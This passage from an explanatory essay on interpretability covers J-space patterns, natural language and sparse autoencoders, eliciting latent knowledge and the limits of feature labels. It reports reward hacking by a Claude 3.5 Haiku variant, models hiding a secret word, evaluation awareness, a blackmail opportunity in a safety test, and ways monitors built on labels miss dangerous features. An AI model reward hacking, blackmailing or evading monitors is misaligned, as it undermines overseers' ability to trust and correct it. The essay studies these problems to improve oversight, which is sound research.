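Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also suppressed the ten most active patterns at every token, across a range of layers. They spared the words the model was about to produce, so that the test would affect its reasoning more than its output. Sonnet still performed close to its normal level at answering multiple-choice questions, classifying the sentiment of a text, judging whether sentences were grammatical and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at translating, summarising, writing sonnets and answering questions that need an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. On these tasks it scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. It did better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

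In a more targeted experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped its J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The model evidently had information about the language that didn't depend on the word "Spanish".

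The same team tested the character counts that models use to decide where to break a line. They gave the model a passage with lines of similar length and one of three tasks. They then replaced any J-space patterns for numbers in the forties with patterns for numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Character counts in the J-space | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Almost none | Line breaks stay in the same place |
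| State the length of a line | Present | "46" becomes "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | Present at more tokens | "F" becomes "S" |

The model needs the line length to continue the passage, but it represents the length in the J-space only when a question requires it. At least 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, and some of it reflects information that people can describe in a few words and the model can report when asked. That percentage therefore doesn't measure how much content is inexpressible.

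The researchers also compared the J-space with features from a sparse autoencoder. Only a small fraction of the features had directions close to the J-space, and the rest mostly represented syntax and other low-level details. This suggests that much of what lies outside the J-space is mundane, although the comparison covers only features that the autoencoder found.

### A method that starts from words

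The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, that the J-space was "built to capture" what a model can report. The researchers defined each of its patterns by its effect on a token, so the fact that they correspond to words is no evidence that the model thinks in words. The informative finding is that the same patterns also affect reasoning that never appears in the model's answer.

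Dehaene and Naccache developed a theory of human consciousness in which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once, and they find close parallels in the J-space. Their theory leads them to expect a limited capacity, so 25 active patterns seemed high to them. They suggest that the method inflates the number, because several words can describe different aspects of one idea. Later experiments supported this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 on the list appeared before the model had read more than the first few. A list of animal names may be the closest the lens can get to the single idea "animals".

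An unfamiliar concept would be harder to recognise in such a list. Because it has no token of its own, it might appear as several loosely related words or not at all. The lens splits or shortens even some familiar concepts. It gives "prompt" and "injection" as separate words for an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, and shows only "black" for "blackmail". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report that they can't make sense of some lists, and don't know whether these come from noise, from concepts without a one-token name, or from real content that they failed to recognise.

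The researchers tried two ways of extending the vocabulary. The template lens uses passages written to lead up to a word to find a pattern for that word. It covers about 12,700 common words, including words that the model splits into several tokens, and it recovered "blackmail" as a whole word. The oracle lens trains a model to propose phrases freely, and in Haiku 4.5 its phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance. This figure isn't comparable with the 10% for the J-space, because the researchers first rescaled the activations so that directions with little variation counted as much as directions with a lot. Longer phrases clearly help with concepts that people can name in several words, though they are less likely to help with a concept that the model uses but can't express in text.

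The model may also reason with patterns that the lens misses. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that word-like patterns may be so important in these models because they produce only text. If so, a model that could also generate images might develop a visual counterpart to the J-space. Reasoning in this visual form would be hard to put into any list of words, although people might understand it from a picture.

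### What a sparse autoencoder leaves unexplained

Sparse autoencoders provide another way to measure how much a description leaves out. An SAE rebuilds an activation from its dictionary only approximately, so the full equation has an extra term:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + e.

The remainder e is what the active features do not rebuild. Labels can describe only the features, so even perfect labels would leave e undescribed. Researchers can calculate an SAE's FVE with the same formula as before, using the squared length of e as the error.

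Part of the remainder may be noise, and part may belong to features that a larger dictionary would have included. Another part may come from representations spread over many features, since an SAE allows only a few to be active at once. Suppose an activation is the sum of 100 equally strong features at right angles to one another. An SAE that has all 100 in its dictionary but uses only 20 at a time would recover 20% of the activation's squared length.

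A representation spread across those 100 features could still have a short description if the features always rise and fall together. They would then form a single direction, v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀₀)/10, and the activation would be 10v. A different dictionary with v as an entry would recover everything with one feature, which might track something as familiar as how formal a text is. The size of the remainder therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the network. If the 100 features varied independently, no single direction could replace them, and a description might need 100 parts, though each part could still be an ordinary concept.

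An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how an SAE can miss something that is easy to put into words. They studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these flaws from fabricated documents about a nonexistent Oxford study. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that include chocolate.

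The team trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder on general text that didn't mention the Oxford study. The SAE had features for particular flaws, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions expressed that idea, and sometimes named the study. A short English phrase could describe the idea, whether it was in the SAE's remainder or scattered among its other features.

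The comparison slightly favours the natural language autoencoder, because its explainer started as a copy of the altered model. The explainer therefore already contained some knowledge of the study and might have used it to fill in details that weren't in the activation. The autoencoder's success also depended on the layer, and those trained on a later layer often mentioned particular flaws but not the general idea.

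### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Share of the variance it accounts for | What the rest may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | 60–80% | Details that didn't fit, mistakes by either model, noise, content that text can't convey |
| J-space | At most 10% | Anything the model isn't ready to put into words, including facts it could report if asked |
| Sparse autoencoder | Depends on the dictionary and on how many features may be active | Missing features, widely spread representations, noise |

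The first two figures are compatible because they measure different things. A description of an activation can mention the length of a line even when the model isn't ready to report it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues similarly suggest that their oracle lens recovers only what the model is ready to express, while a natural language autoencoder is meant to rebuild the entire activation. The difference between the figures gives some support to the view that ordinary language is enough, since text seems able to convey much more than the model is ready to say at any one moment. But the reconstructor is a copy of the network, which gives it advantages over a human reader, so it's unclear how much of this a person could learn from the text.

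None of the measures shows whether the unexplained part affects the network's predictions. Researchers could test this by replacing an activation with its rebuilt version and checking how much the predictions change, as Bills and colleagues did for single neurons with ablation scoring. If the predictions stayed almost the same, most of the missing 20 to 40% would probably be noise or unimportant detail. If they became much worse, something important would be missing, but the test wouldn't show whether words could express it.

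Researchers could test whether language is the obstacle by comparing readable descriptions with an unrestricted code, giving both the same number of bits and the same amount of training. If the code recovered much more of what affects the network's predictions, and the gap remained with longer descriptions and more training, the requirement to write readable text would be the likely cause. The early runs in which FVE rose as the text became garbled suggest that such a gap might exist, but those runs had no readable counterpart with the same capacity and training.

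## Whether an explainer reports the network's concept or a plausible human one

A description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation represents. Explainers learn mostly from human writing, so their mistakes are likely to be familiar ideas that sound right to readers. AI safety researchers described a very similar problem in 2021, which is how to get an AI system to report what it knows instead of what people would expect to hear.

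### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system includes a predictor that takes the view from a camera and a plan for operating the machinery, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

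A plan could look good because its predicted video shows a diamond, even if the plan ends with the diamond stolen and a picture of it fixed in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such information truthfully.

An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple situations where they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator answers from the predictor's own representation of the situation. The human simulator answers with what a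 person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | Yes |

People can grade only the answers in the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If graders sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

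Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to separate the two. For example, the person who planned the tampering could supply the correct answers, since that person knows about tricks that an observer would miss. But a reporter that simulated an extremely careful observer would also pass this test, and it would still miss tampering that relied on undiscovered physics. Another idea is to favour simpler reporters, because a human simulator must contain a model of how people reason. But a larger predictor may need a more complicated translator, which could be more complex than the simulator. They found a counterexample to each method they tried, but they thought the problem might still be solved.

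### Ontology mismatch

Direct translation is easiest when the predictor's categories are close to human ones. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The translator only has to find the diamond and check which of these places it is in.

An ontology mismatch makes this harder. In Christiano and colleagues' standard example, people think in terms of rigid bodies and Newtonian fluids, while the AI models the world as atoms and empty space. "Diamond" isn't one of the AI's categories, so the translator has to work out which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond on a pedestal. Christiano and colleagues find this picture useful but don't think such a mismatch is very likely. They worry more about messy cases, in which a network's internal variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions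 of human concepts and may have no short explanation.

When the Alignment Research Center announced its report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents gives conditions under which such a mapping exists, but it doesn't ensure that training will find it.

### From the vault to feature labels

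The parts of the thought experiment correspond roughly to the parts of a labelling pipeline.

| Guarding the diamond | Labelling a feature |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Network under study |
| Reporter | Explainer |
| Video and plan | Passages on which the feature is active |
| People's answers in simple cases | People's judgements of whether a label fits |
| Direct translator | Explainer that states what the feature responds to |
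| Human simulator | Explainer that states what a person would guess from the passages |

In the standard labelling loop, the explainer is in the same position as the human simulator. It receives passages and activity levels, which a person could also read, and nothing about how the network uses the feature. This should produce labels that almost fit, such as "references to coffee" for a feature that also responds to "coffin". An explainer that reads activations directly, as in a natural language autoencoder, could in principle report either the network's concept or a plausible human one.

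Labelling is easier than the vault problem in one important respect, because researchers can run a network on any text and measure a feature's activity, whereas nobody in the thought experiment can look behind the faked video. If a label implies that a feature should be active on a passage where it is inactive, the label is wrong, however convincing people find it.

Labelling is harder in another respect. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to questions with clear answers in human terms, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The question of what an unfamiliar feature responds to may have no answer in human terms, so even a reporter that solved the vault problem perfectly could fail to produce a useful label.

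The advantage of measured activity also depends on how researchers compare it with the label. Usually a scoring model reads the label and predicts the activity. This model has also learned from human text, so it may apply a familiar phrase more reliably than an odd rule. Berthon and colleagues similarly found that neither the word "XNOR" nor a description of the operation helped models apply it. A correct but strangely worded label could therefore score lower than a familiar one that is slightly wrong. Researchers could avoid this by writing the label as a program, because a computer applies an odd rule as exactly as a familiar one.

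### How a familiar label can beat the true one

Suppose the choice is between a familiar label and an unfamiliar one, and the unfamiliar one is true. Before any testing, the odds are 50 to 1 in favour of the familiar label. These starting odds are correct if familiar labels are right 50 times as often as unfamiliar ones in such cases.

The researchers then test both labels on 1,000 texts. The labels make the same predictions on 995 of them, so those texts favour neither. On each of the other five, the measured activity is twice as probable if the unfamiliar label is true. Together these five texts favour the true label by

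2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 to 1.

The final odds are 50 to 32 for the familiar label, a probability of about 61%. The wrong label is still more probable, even though every text that could distinguish the two was evidence against it.

One more such text would reverse the result, making the odds 64 to 50 for the true label. But only one in 200 texts is of this kind, so the researchers would have to test about 200 more at random to find one. A random sample of 20 would have only about a 10% chance of including any. If the researchers instead picked ten texts on which the labels disagree, the evidence would favor the true label by 1,024 to 1, making the odds about 20 to 1 for that label.

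A biased scoring model could make random testing favour the wrong label. Suppose it applies the unfamiliar label a little less reliably, so that on each of the 995 other texts the measured activity seems 1% less probable under that label than under the familiar one. Over all 995 texts, this bias favours the familiar label by about 22,000 to 1, which far outweighs the 32 to 1 in favour of the unfamiliar one. Testing another 1,000 random texts would make the wrong label look more certain.

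### What the training of natural language autoencoders rewards

The explainer in a natural language autoencoder gets the activation itself, but it first learns to imitate summaries based on guesses. To produce these summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of a passage that a language model would most need to predict the next words. Claude saw only the text, so it had to imagine what the other model might be processing. The team acknowledges that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The explainer therefore learns to write plausible accounts of a model's thinking before it gets any reward for rebuilding an activation.

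Later training also discourages the explainer from moving far from that starting point. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a penalty that grows as the explainer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after learning from the summaries. Training therefore balances better reconstruction against keeping the original style. The penalty helps keep the descriptions readable, and the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings did survive training. But the penalty also discourages unusual wording, which an unfamiliar concept might need.

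To find out how often the descriptions were false, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out claims about the input text and check them. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction kept improving. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details such as names or quotations. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't include. Most of the other false claims also fit the subject of the text, which makes them easy to believe.

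The team found two signs that a claim is true, though neither is reliable for a single claim. Deleting true claims from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and true claims were more likely to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers read descriptions for themes and give more weight to anything that recurs. This is sensible for familiar content, but an unfamiliar concept might share its general theme with a familiar one and differ only in the details, which researchers ignore when they read this way.

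These checks all test claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. They don't show how often the explainer is right about what the model is thinking. Outside evidence has supported some claims of that sort. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for and found faulty training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. This is a single case, so it doesn't establish an error rate.

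Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction can't provide the missing check, because it tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is true. They imagine a description with two parts. The first lists apologetic words that the activation responds to, such as "sorry", and the second explains the activation as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part might be enough to rebuild the activation. Replacing the second with a false account of the activation's purpose would change the reconstruction score only as much as the new words happened to move the rebuilt activation.

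An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) supports this for claims about the text. It used a released autoencoder for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how closely the reconstructor reproduced an activation from different descriptions. The explainer's description gave a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. A harder test compared the explainer's description with copies that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, so the reconstructor may have been doing no better than chance.

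The experiment covered one autoencoder, used only 35 conversations in the harder test, and assumed that the explainer's original descriptions were true. If the result holds more widely, training barely penalizes the explainer for a false detail, which would help explain why the rate of false claims stayed flat while reconstruction improved.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

A description can also be true but reveal nothing about the network, because the explainer may have supplied the facts itself. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They define privileged information as information that people can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They studied two methods older than natural language autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a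 language model while it reads a prompt and lets the model complete the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

The researchers first gave Llama 3.1 8B some standard test questions, such as which currency a country uses, along with the original text and no activations. It answered 64% correctly. LIT also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes 38%. An explainer could therefore do well on these tests even if all it learned from the activations was what the text said.

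For a stricter test, Li and colleagues invented a set of people and trained a network on their biographies. The explainer hadn't seen the biographies, so it could find out about these people only from the network's activations. The researchers made three versions:

- **Details that fit the name**, such as a likely country of origin. LIT named the right country 72% of the time.
- **Shuffled details**, so that a name was no longer a clue. LIT's score for the country fell to 3%.
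- **Entirely made-up names and details.** Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of question.

When the network had learned the shuffled details, the explainers' answers matched the original details more closely than the shuffled ones. The researchers also tested the reverse case, in which the explainer had learned about the made-up people and the network had not. The explainer still answered correctly between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

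These explainers behaved much like human simulators, except that they reported what they themselves would believe. The scores of zero may overstate the problem, though, because the activations may not have contained much of the information in an accessible form. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained on the activations scored only 18% to 38%.

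More recent results for natural language autoencoders are better. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, when a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. With nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried for each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen could not or would not report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so this information wasn't hidden from every reader.

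Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each altered model and had an autoencoder describe the difference. For most of the altered models, the description revealed the word.

These two results are good evidence that natural language autoencoders can report more than the input text. But the explainer already has words for age groups, historical periods and secret words, so the experiments don't show what it would write about a concept it had no words for.

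### Testing on cases where the answers differ

Li and colleagues suggest asking the explainer questions that it and the network under study would answer differently. If the explainer switches to the network's answer when it receives the network's activations, it is probably reading them. Researchers can test labels in the same way, as the example with 50 to 1 odds showed. They can write several competing labels for a feature, search for texts where the labels imply different results, and measure the feature on those texts.

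Testing competing labels against each other only helps if one of them is close to the truth. If they are all familiar but wrong, the test will pick the least bad one. Researchers can also collect the texts on which the best label fails. If the failures have something in common, the feature probably follows a different rule, even if nobody can state it yet.

Christiano and colleagues considered a similar check for the vault, which would compare the reporter's answers in two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. A human simulator would report only the obvious tampering. However, they worried that a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent. The check is more dependable for labels because it compares them with measured activity rather than with more answers from the same reporter.

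### Intervening on the network

Šekrst and Geld regard intervention as the best available test of an explanation. In their main example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature that seemed to represent Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label "Texas" had been badly wrong, the replacement would probably not have had this effect.

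However, two different labels can predict the same effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They couldn't observe the suspicion, so they changed things that should affect it. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned testing more often on test transcripts than in ordinary use, and more often when the researchers steered the model's activations towards awareness of being tested. The descriptions generally mentioned testing less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

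Šekrst and Geld reply that a feature for artificial-looking prompts would have behaved in the same way. To distinguish a belief about being tested from a response to artificial prompts, researchers would need cases where only one of the two is expected. They could use a clumsy, artificial-looking request from a real user, or a completely realistic one that the model has been told is a test. Finding such disagreement cases again depends on somebody thinking of the alternative explanation, and people are least likely to think of one that involves an unfamiliar concept.

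### Letting the explainer decline

Most explainers have to produce a label for every feature. Researchers could let them answer "no adequate description" instead, but they would have to choose the scoring carefully. Denamganaï points out that if any true description earns the reward, an explainer can score well by saying almost nothing, such as "the model is processing text".

Bazzani and Mossing ran into a version of this problem. They added a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, with a language model as the judge. Doing this only briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague and full of hedges.

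A simple scoring rule could discourage both bluffing and vagueness. Suppose a correct and specific label earns one point, a wrong one loses three, and declining scores zero. If p is the probability that the label is right, offering it earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only if p is above 75%. In the earlier example, the familiar label had a probability of 61% after the five disagreement cases, so the explainer should decline. But before it saw those cases, the same label had a probability of 98%, and the explainer would have offered it with confidence. Permission to decline is therefore of little use unless the explainer also sees the evidence against its favourite answer.

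Declining to label a feature wouldn't show that it was unfamiliar either, because the explainer should also decline when a feature is noise or a mixture of several concepts. The declined features would form a list to investigate, which is still more useful than confident labels that hide them.

### What a monitor built from labels would miss

A developer who monitors a model through labelled features has to choose which features to watch, usually by searching the labels for words such as "deception". The search would miss a dangerous feature with a harmless-sounding label. It would also miss a dangerous feature whose concept has no human name, unless the explainer happened to give it a label containing one of the search words.

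A good test score is reassuring only while new texts resemble the test texts. In the example with 1,000 texts, the familiar label made the same predictions as the true one 99.5% of the time. If half the texts that reached the monitor came from the small group on which the labels disagree, the two labels would give different predictions on half of them, even though neither the network nor the label had changed. The vault example shows how such a shift could happen without any intention to deceive. A system that searches for plans that look good to people will tend to find plans that only look good. Similarly, training a model to avoid setting off a monitor could favour behaviour that the monitor's labels don't cover.

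A monitor could read an autoencoder's descriptions instead of fixed labels, but those descriptions can omit even familiar things. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than this suspicion appeared in the autoencoder's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling, because they described only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. Yet even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not include it. This case is a good reason for regulators not to treat the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence, which Šekrst and Geld warn they might do.

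As a partial safeguard, a monitor could flag activations that the reconstructor rebuilds unusually badly, since the description must have left something out. This doesn't require a name for the concept. The monitor would raise many false alarms, because noise can also cause a poor reconstruction, and it could miss an unfamiliar concept if the description just quoted the text.
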